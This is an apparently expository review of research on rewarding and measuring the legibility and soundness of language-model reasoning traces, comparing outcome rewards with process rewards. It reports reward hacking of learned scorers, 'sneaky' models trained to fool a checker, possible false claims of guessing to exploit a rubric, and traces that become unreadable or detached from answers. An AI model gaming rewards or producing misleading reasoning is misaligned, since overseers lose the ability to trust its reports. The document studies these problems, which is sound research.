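Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wrote a prompt that lets a language model rate legibility and completeness separately. They call completeness "coverage".

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Totally unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary intermediate steps |
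| 1 | Mostly unintelligible apart from small pieces, or only a few parts in the prompt's language | Just a few of the relevant concepts and steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't, or a mix of languages | Some relevant concepts and steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the necessary steps, but not all |
| 4 | Totally understandable, easy to follow and entirely in the prompt's language | All the reasoning needed to reach the final output |

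The intended reader is the person who wrote the prompt, working without outside help. The grading prompt illustrates the scores with a right triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4. A full derivation of the third side, 5, in English gets 4 for both legibility and coverage. The same reasoning in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 comes from. Correct arithmetic that never mentions Pythagoras's theorem gets 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage.

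In another example, the trace correctly derives 5, then discards it and uses a made-up "Newton's law of triangles" to calculate 2.92. The final response is still 5, and the trace scores 4 on both rubrics because it contains the reasoning needed for the answer and a reader can follow it. A high score on these rubrics is therefore no evidence that the reasoning is valid.

Emmons and colleagues rate only traces that lead to correct answers on hard tasks. On easy tasks, a model may not need its written reasoning, which could then be a justification added afterwards. Wrong answers often come with confused traces, so if these were included, the ratings would partly reflect the model's ability. A trace that admits to guessing on a multiple-choice question receives full coverage, because the admission leaves nothing hidden. The researchers accept that a model could exploit this rule by falsely claiming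 to guess.

The study tested five models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, ARC AGI and AIME, and used two versions of Gemini as judges. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Legibility, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Coverage, Pro as judge | Coverage, Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81 | 99.72 | 99.38 | 99.49 |
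| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94 | 99.89 | 97.89 | 98.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71 | 99.59 | 96.71 | 96.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20 | 97.84 | 98.14 | 96.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33 | 93.61 | 95.27 | 94.04 |

No trace scored below 2 for legibility. Traces lost points mainly for being repetitive or convoluted, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Coverage was a bigger problem than legibility. Some of R1's traces lacked most of the required calculations, and some of Qwen3's seemed to hide a guess at a crucial step.

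Emmons and colleagues regard most of the differences between models as negligible. Changing the judge lowers Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, which is more than the largest gap between models under the original judge. The scores are also so close to the maximum that an improvement from a better training method would be hard to detect.

The researchers tested the judge on traces they had deliberately damaged. They first altered a good solution to a chemistry problem by hand and revised the judge's prompt until its scores matched their expectations. They then damaged a larger set automatically. Encoding the text, rewriting it in a fictional language or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility scores to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage scores but often left legibility scores high. So the judge can detect serious damage and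 distinguish legibility from coverage. The tests don't establish that it can detect subtler differences, or that its scores match how well people follow the traces.

Emmons and colleagues recommend against using the scores as a training objective, because the scores could then stop reflecting what they were meant to measure. More generally, rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it less revealing.

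### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Another approach is to test whether a trace helps its reader. The repeated-completion scores used to label PRM training data don't test this, because they measure how close the solution is to the answer rather than how clear it is. If the first line were "the answer is 240" and that was correct, nearly every completion would succeed, although the line explains nothing. A capable model may also fill gaps that would stop a human reader.

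Roytburg and colleagues address the second problem by giving the trace to much weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic questions from the American law school entrance test (LSAT). They cut each trace after every third sentence and had a weaker model continue it. The two main weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems all 12 models had solved.

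"First-order transfer utility" is the weaker models' average accuracy over all the cutting points. A trace scores highly if even its early parts are enough for a weak model to finish the problem. A trace that states the answer at the start would also score highly, so "second-order transfer utility" measures how evenly the help is distributed. The researchers find the earliest point in each trace at which the weak model succeeds, then calculate the entropy of those points, which is low if they cluster and high if they are spread out.

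The table gives each model's rank, with 1 the best. Models with less length, redundancy and backtracking rank higher on those measures. Redundancy is the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one. For backtracking, a judge model counts how many times the trace abandons an approach.

| Model | Accuracy, % | First-order transfer | Second-order transfer | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking |
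|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
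| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues overstate this result when they say that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. The two GPT-OSS models fit that description, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate, rank first and third. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer, which they call weak. The overall ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17.

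The relation with length is stronger, at +0.68. Longer traces help weak models more, perhaps because they skip fewer steps. Length doesn't explain everything, since the ranking adjusted for length still correlates at 0.73 with the original. The results also don't come mainly from traces that reveal the answer early, since leaving out every excerpt that already contained the answer produced a ranking that agreed with the original at 0.84 on average. The rankings of the 12 models were also similar for both weak models.

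A long, repetitive trace can work very well for a small model that processes all of it but be tiresome for a person to read. First-order transfer seems to measure completeness more than ease of reading.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether high transfer utility makes errors easier to catch, by having weak models judge whether whole traces were correct. On mathematics with planted errors, transfer utility correlated at 0.90 with precision, the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong. The correlation was 0.87 for naturally occurring errors, but fell to 0.48 after adjusting for length. On logic questions with planted errors, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about traces with high transfer utility, but didn't clearly catch more of the wrong ones. On graduate-level science, no relation remained after adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that small models lack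 the scientific knowledge to check such traces, however thorough they are.

The average step score from a PRM for mathematics had almost no correlation with transfer utility, so a high PRM score is poor evidence that a weaker reader can use the trace.

Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of human readers is a limitation of their study. The study's 12 models also differ in size, training data and much else, so the rankings can't show which reward makes a trace more useful.

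### Whether people can check the solution

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran tests with human readers. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only right answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

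The researchers showed 75 contractors solutions from different stages of training. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator, and each saw an equal mix of right and wrong solutions. Over nearly 16,000 judgements, they reliably told right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but were noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

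Kirchner and colleagues then tried to preserve legibility by also rewarding solutions that a smaller model could check. They call the smaller model a verifier, but it is a learned scorer rather than a program, and is closer to an ORM. Each round of their "checkability training" has two stages:

1. The small checker learns to predict whether a solution's answer is right, using solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds.
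2. The large model is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that convince the checker, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.

The next checker trains on the sneaky solutions along with the rest, so it should become harder to fool. No one labels individual steps.

Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". They say it may be avoidable, because one model could reason in whatever way is most accurate and a second could turn the result into a readable proof.

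Kirchner and colleagues found it most effective to give a fixed penalty to any solution that the checker scored below average, whether or not its answer suited the assigned role (right for a helpful solution, wrong for a sneaky one). Training went less well when they used the checker's score only for solutions whose answers suited the role. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the checker could tell them apart without examining the mathematics. They didn't test this second version on people, and they note that better settings might have improved it.

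The checker's size mattered too. Training worked with checkers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. With one ten times smaller, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. With a checker as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Training a model to make its reasoning acceptable to another strong model may therefore do little to make that reasoning readable to people.

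The main human result is fairly well supported, but it covers only easy, standardised problems. Because of the time limit, the test measures how quickly people can check a solution, which puts long but clear solutions at a disadvantage. The researchers also seem to have scored the contractors' judgements against the final answer, so a contractor who rejected a solution with the right answer because it contained a wrong step would count as mistaken. If correctness-only training produced more solutions of this kind, part of the apparent loss of legibility would be a loss of validity.

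The separate finding that people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions is much less certain. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### Human checks and controlled comparisons

To show that a reward makes reasoning more legible, a study needs a measure that reflects what human readers can do and a comparison between models that differ only in the training signal. Most of the measures meet one of these conditions at best.

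| Measure | Check against people | Comparison of training signals |
|---|---|---|
| Trace error rate | People mark the solutions, with weak agreement | Yes, outcome and process feedback on one base model |
| CoT-Pass@K | People checked selected difficult cases | One model before and after outcome training |
| Share of words in the target language | No test of readers | Yes, with and without the language reward |
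| Legibility and coverage rubrics | Tests with damaged traces, but no reader study | No, five separately developed models |
| Transfer utility | No test of readers | No, 12 models that differ in many ways |
| Timed checking by contractors | People do the checking | Yes, correctness alone and correctness plus checkability |

None of these experiments tests the common assumption that process rewards make reasoning easier for people to read. The experiment with timed checking comes closest to meeting both conditions, but neither of its rewards scored individual steps. DeepMind compared outcome and process feedback, but its raters looked only for errors.

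## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Supporters of pure outcome rewards argue that a verifier takes few resources to run and is hard to exploit, because persuasive but mistaken working can't raise the score. They also expect good reasoning to emerge without its own reward. Sound reasoning is the most reliable way to reach a right answer on hard problems, so training that makes right answers more likely should make sound reasoning more likely too.

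### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of training, in which a model imitates human solutions, because those solutions often leave out reflection and checking. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each. That comes to roughly 5.3 million traces, about 70 times as many as people labelled for OpenAI's PRM800K. A verifier can score them all with little computation.

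The model's reasoning traces grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reflections. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pretrained models already have much of the potential for this kind of reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power bring it out.

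It is less clear how much the reward contributed, because the base model's pretraining data already included a lot of mathematics and code and some answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning models. The trained model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. But two other small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% through outcome training and 72.6% by imitating R1's traces. An outcome reward can only reinforce good reasoning that the model already produces some of the time, so it works much better with a strong base model.

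DeepSeek's researchers also tried PRMs and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

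The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that process reward models (PRMs) were good at reranking finished responses and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It gives no figures for these attempts, and it cautions that their failure doesn't show that PRMs can't work.

Reward hacking is a risk with any learned scorer, and DeepSeek avoided outcome reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason. It did use a learned reward model for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. That model rated the final summary and not the reasoning, so the result is a reason to distrust learned scorers in general, but it doesn't show that step scores are especially easy to exploit.

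Verifiers make mistakes too. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a manual check of several rule-based verifiers for mathematics. One lost the exponent when it read a², and another could misjudge unusual formatting or problems with more than one answer. Programmers can find and fix such bugs more easily than a PRM's errors, but until they do, the policy receives some wrong rewards.

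A more serious limitation is that many tasks have no short answer to compare. DeepSeek acknowledges this for writing, and it also applies to mathematical proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the company trained a language model to check proofs and used it to train a proof writer, with the stated aim of overcoming the limits of final-answer rewards. A further check looks for problems that the proof checker has made up. DeepSeek had rejected learned scorers earlier in 2025, but by November it was using one for a task that a simple verifier couldn't handle.

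### A theorem about learning from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, outcome rewards have a much smaller disadvantage in learning efficiency than they seem to. A common argument for process rewards is that a single score for a long solution doesn't show which steps earned it, so a model should need far more examples to learn from outcomes than from steps.

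In this setting, an old policy has produced n attempts at a task with H steps. Each step earns a reward that depends on the current situation (the "state") and the policy's action. The learner receives every step's reward under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. The goal is to learn a better policy from these records.

One method estimates step rewards from data that records only total rewards. It uses half the data to choose, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision.

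The new policy will behave differently from the old one, so the learned rewards have to be accurate for behaviour that may be rare in the data. The coverage assumption limits how rare that behaviour can be. The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio, across all states and possible steps, of how often the new policy takes a step in a given state to how often the old one did.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the better option. The new policy takes each of those steps twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But it follows that exact sequence of 20 steps about a million times as often (2²⁰). Researchers had generally thought that learning from totals would depend on the second number, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem shows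 that it can depend on the first:

$$\left|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here J(π) is the true average total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) is its average under the learned step rewards. |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ omits a constant factor. If the right-hand side is small for every candidate policy, the learner can choose among them almost as well as if it knew the true step rewards.

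The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A learned reward function might be 0.5 too high early in an attempt and 0.5 too low later, and still give the right total. But suppose two beginnings lead to the same state, and the learned rewards are 0.5 too high for one and exactly right for the other. What follows depends only on the state, so the data will contain the same continuations after both. The same continuation cannot cancel both an error of 0.5 and an error of zero, so some totals must be wrong, and the fitting procedure will detect the error.

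In states that the old policy visited often, the accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same whichever path the policy took to get there. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often as the old policy did. So along most of the new policy's attempts, the errors before and after each state are nearly fixed and almost cancel, even if the old policy never followed that exact sequence.

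The learned step rewards don't have to match the true ones. If they are always 0.1 too high at the second step and 0.1 too low at the third, every total is still correct. So the theorem shows that totals are enough to find a good policy, but not that they reveal which steps were wrong.

### What the theorem leaves open

The strongest objection is that the coverage assumption fits language models badly. When a model writes text, the state is normally everything it has written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Taking a particular last step therefore means having written one particular solution from start to finish. In the example with 20 steps, C would rise from 2 to about a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage become essentially the same when each token is a step. Process supervision also needs more data as C grows, so outcome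 supervision may still be no worse, but the guarantee is of little practical use for either when C is that large.

The factors that depend on H can also be large. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed C, the bound on the data required grows as H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. This is an upper bound, and training may need less in practice, but "no harder up to polynomial factors" can still allow a big difference in the amount of data needed.

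The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas GRPO keeps generating new attempts as the policy changes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, with an algorithm whose data requirement again grows with H³ and a measure of coverage. But they also construct a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards as the number of parameters in the reward function grows. The two results are compatible because the coverage measure can be very large.

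Chen and colleagues also show that fitting step rewards first and then using them can fail when the learner gathers its own data, because it can get stuck collecting attempts that never correct its mistaken reward estimates. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and predictions of future reward together, but the general version requires an optimisation that they describe as computationally inefficient. Neither paper analyses GRPO with a verifier, the method that most developers use.

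Flawed reasoning raises a different problem, because the theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, so a bad step lowers the total. A verifier that checks only the final answer can give full reward to a response with bad steps, as it did for Response B in the earlier example, which had two errors. More data won't help a learner detect errors that don't affect the reward. The theorem compares two ways of learning the same goal, but much of the argument for process rewards is that sound reasoning is a different goal from right answers.

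### Step rewards calculated from outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also show how to construct a process reward from outcomes alone, using what reinforcement learning theory calls the advantage function. In GRPO, an advantage compares a whole response with others in its group. Here it compares one step with the average step that a chosen policy μ would take from the same point:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

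V is the average final reward when μ continues from state s, and Q is the average when step a comes next and μ continues from there. If μ succeeds half the time from some point in a solution, and three quarters of the time after a particular next step, that step has an advantage, Q − V, of +0.25.

They prove that, for any policy μ, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest outcome reward. When a model writes text, each step's advantage is the change it makes in the chance of success. These changes add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start. That starting chance is the same for every response to a problem, so ranking policies by total advantage also ranks them by outcome.

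Using Q itself as the reward doesn't have this property. For example, a two-step problem might have two possible methods. The routine method leads to the right answer 60% of the time, whatever the second step is. The harder method always works if the second step is right, but μ finds that step only 10% of the time. If μ chooses each method half the time, it starts with a 35% chance of success.

| Plan | Q after each step | Total Q | Advantage of each step | Total advantage | Chance of success |
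|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine method | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.25, 0 | +0.25 | 60% |
| Harder method, right second step | 0.1, 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.25, +0.9 | +0.65 | 100% |

Adding up Q favours the routine method, while adding up advantages favours the method that always works. The step labels in Math-Shepherd estimate Q by recording how often completions succeed. The theorem is therefore a reason to reward changes in those scores instead of the scores themselves.

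This result supports outcome rewards more than it may seem to. Developers can have detailed step rewards without human labels, but these rewards have the same goal as the verifier, so a wrong step that makes the right answer more likely has a positive advantage. The result also doesn't guarantee faster learning. If μ almost never succeeds, early steps get advantages close to zero and nearly all the reward arrives at the end, as it would with a plain outcome reward. Estimating the advantages also takes many extra completions, and errors in the estimates add up over the steps.

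### Whether sound reasoning becomes more common

Wen and colleagues argue directly that outcome rewards favour valid reasoning, and support this with a short proof. Let s be the share of a policy's traces that are sound, a the chance that a sound trace gives the right answer, and b the chance that an unsound one does. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

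where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as a is greater than b, training on average makes sound traces more likely and unsound ones less likely.

In the earlier example, 60% of traces are sound, sound traces always succeed and unsound ones succeed 20% of the time. The average advantage is then +0.69 for sound traces and −1.03 for unsound ones. The unsound average is negative because most unsound traces fail, but one that reaches the right answer still gets +0.69, the same as a sound trace. Training therefore favours the kinds of unsound reasoning that tend to reach the right answer, which can raise b. Wen and colleagues expect b to fall as training goes on, but their proof doesn't establish this. They acknowledge that a may not exceed b on some problems, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

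The proof also applies to features other than soundness, because any feature that correlates with right answers has a positive average advantage. Wen and colleagues use the same argument to explain why R1-Zero's traces grew longer, and suggest it may also explain why models overthink simple problems.

Their experiments provide better evidence than the proof. Besides comparing finished models using CoT-Pass@K, they repeated the outcome training of Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics questions. They called a question easy if the base model solved it at least once in 64 attempts, and hard otherwise. The same judge model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, assessed the reasoning. The share of right answers that had valid reasoning rose from the start of training and kept rising, on both easy and hard questions. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 also improved within the first 20 training steps, so the improvement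 carried over to problems outside the training set.

The improvement was slow, however. On hard questions, the share of answers that were right rose faster than the share of right answers that had valid reasoning. The run also reached only about 44% accuracy, while the developers of the training recipe had reported more than 50%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the remaining flawed reasoning is one reason this kind of training gives disappointing results on Qwen2.5-32B, and they call for methods that reward correct reasoning more directly.

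The main weakness of this evidence is that it compares outcome training with no training. It shows that reasoning can improve without process rewards, but a process reward might have improved it faster or further. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* examines another problem, which is that valid reasoning may play little part in producing the answer.

### Outcome training for judges

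DeepMind's ORM partly learned to check steps from outcome labels. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues used this effect in a training method called TIPS, which rewards a judge only for its verdict on the whole solution. TIPS needed only 3,200 labelled solutions to produce large gains on ProcessBench. The better of the two 4-billion-parameter judges reached an F1 score of 85.2, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on OpenAI's human step labels, though that PRM used a different base model.

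Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a result from information theory. The judge's written reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are valid:

> uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty about the outcome once the validity of every step is known

Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and the judge can't tell them apart at first, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the judge ends up wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid usually settles whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about which steps are valid. If the last term were 0.5 bits, the minimum would fall to 0.03. The result guarantees only that the reasoning contains this information,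 not that the judge labels the steps correctly.

Tasks for AI agents, such as searching for information or using software tools, are closer to the second case, because an agent can fail by leaving out a necessary action. After training on agent tasks, the same two models improved by only 2.5 and 5.4 points at finding the first error, to 45.0% and 49.1%. A larger model gained an average of 4.5 points across four benchmarks, but most of this came from a 17.2-point gain on one of them, and its score fell on another. The mathematics and agent tests are scored differently, so the gains aren't exactly comparable.

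Two human annotators also checked one trained judge's feedback on 60 mathematical solutions and found that it had identified the first error and explained it correctly in 38. Better error-finding helped less with choosing among solutions. When the stronger judge picked one of eight solutions to each problem, training raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 73.3%.

The most important objection is that TIPS trains a model to judge solutions rather than to solve problems. To test whether this matters, Fan and colleagues gave one of the 4-billion-parameter models ordinary outcome training on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8. The model learned to find mistakes only when it was rewarded for correct verdicts on solutions. The study is therefore weak evidence that outcome rewards improve a solver's own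 reasoning.

It may even help the case for process rewards, because it offers a cheap way to get step labels, and DeepSeek's objections to PRMs included the cost and quality of those labels. But a TIPS judge that scores a policy's steps during training is still a learned scorer, and the policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

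## The case for rewarding the steps

Supporters of process rewards argue that outcome rewards teach bad reasoning by rewarding it when it reaches the right answer. How much this matters depends on how often this happens and how reliably the steps can be judged.

### What an outcome reward pays for

Ye and colleagues' formula gives the expected outcome reward from α, the share of responses with valid reasoning (which they assume always succeeds), and ε, the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer:

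$$R = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha + \varepsilon$$

If α is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the expected reward is 0.64. Invalid reasoning contributes 0.04 of that, so about 6% of the right answers are flawed. If training then raises ε to 0.2, the reward rises to 0.68, as in the earlier example. Better reasoning would produce the same reward if it raised α to about 0.644 while ε stayed at 0.1. Better guessing leaves the share of sound responses unchanged and nearly doubles the flawed share of right answers.

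In this example, a small rise in α still increases the share of right answers by 0.9 times its size (1 − ε), while a small rise in ε increases it by only 0.4 times its size (1 − α). The argument therefore holds only if better guessing is easier to learn than better reasoning. It is strongest on problems that the policy can seldom solve, where 1 − α is close to 1. With α at 0.05 and ε at 0.1, about two thirds of the right answers are flawed. The argument is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that valid reasoning became more common among right answers during outcome training, because α and ε can change together.

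Realistic values of ε vary widely. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) split the chance of success in the same way and estimated how often a blind guess would be right. On a question with four options, it is right 25% of the time. About a quarter of the problems in their MATH training set have a whole-number answer between −10 and 10, and on those a guess within the range is right 4.8% of the time. A guess at an algebraic expression is practically never right. Always answering "2" scores 2.7%. Wang and colleagues give 20.6% as the score for picking at random among the ten most common answers, but that is the share of problems the ten answers cover together. A random pick would score about a tenth of that, or 2%.

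However, flawed reasoning reaches the right answer much more often than blind guessing does. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge model mark every step in about 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote to mathematics training problems. Of the 785 solutions with at least one wrong step, 194 reached the right answer, so ε is about 0.25. Those 194 made up half of all the solutions that reached the right answer. The estimate of ε may be too high if the judge counted harmless slips as errors.

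The same data can test the assumption that valid reasoning always leads to the right answer. Of 212 solutions with no wrong step, 18 had a wrong answer, so valid reasoning led to the right answer about 92% of the time. This slightly lowers the value of valid reasoning, but the argument still holds.

Outcome rewards also discourage the correct steps in solutions with wrong answers, and in the same sample 49.9% of the steps in those solutions were correct. Xie and colleagues tried to fix both flaws by having GPT-5 compare right and wrong solutions to each problem and write a list of criteria. A judge matched each criterion to a step, and training added the step's score to the ordinary outcome advantage. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.3% under DAPO with outcome rewards alone. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 75.8%, compared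 with 72.3%. Some of this gain may come from GPT-5's knowledge of the problems, which the outcome-trained models didn't have. But giving the criteria scores to whole responses instead of single steps produced only 69.0% and 73.1%.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A trace can be free of errors and still have nothing to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* introduces two measures of this. For the first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), the researchers cut a trace of T tokens short after each token k and force the model to answer at once. They then compare p_k, the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point, with p_T, its probability after the whole trace:

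$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% at the start and 95% at the end, CIR is below 0.01 (in bits). If the probability jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through, CIR is about 0.36.

The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Another model follows the trace, with its final answer deleted, to produce an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A trace containing only "apply each operation in turn" should fail, because a model without the question has nothing to apply the operations to. The researchers call SR permissive, since a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

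Qwen2.5-3B was trained with outcome-only GRPO on 40 kinds of task, including matrix puzzles, geometry and word sorting. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was practically fixed before it started writing. On matrix puzzles it became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

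The decline happened mostly on tasks where written reasoning didn't help. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, models trained to answer directly were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models that wrote out their reasoning. On the other tasks, the reasoning models led by 18 points. On the hardest level of MATH, outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. So outcome rewards can strengthen reasoning when the task requires it, but they do nothing to preserve it otherwise.

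Neither measure covers validity. The researchers illustrate the improvement on MATH with a problem about the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a tilted square with an area of 4.5. The trained model's trace is detailed and leads clearly to the right answer, but it describes the wrong shape, a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) and an area of ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5.

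The researchers then added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with a weight of 1. Rewarding either measure raised it and generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. SR still improved when they deleted restatements of the question from the traces, so the models weren't simply copying the question to help the reader.

But a trace can earn these rewards without being sound. After training with the CIR reward, one model answered a puzzle about a string of ones and zeros by filling two lists with unexplained three-digit numbers. Both rewards also give the whole trace a single score, so the experiment supports rewarding something besides the answer, but not necessarily each step.

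Imitation also worked on eight tasks with low scores. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model, then gave it ordinary outcome training. CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy was also higher.

### Miracle Steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied right answers with invalid reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B with outcome rewards, and four annotators checked 680 of its responses and sorted the flawed right answers into six types.

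| Type | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the correct result after invalid steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
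| Irrelevant errors | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A lenient teacher might forgive some of these, but probably not a Miracle Step. In a typical case, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct answer, x = 73.

Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembers such answers from pretraining. They made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw.

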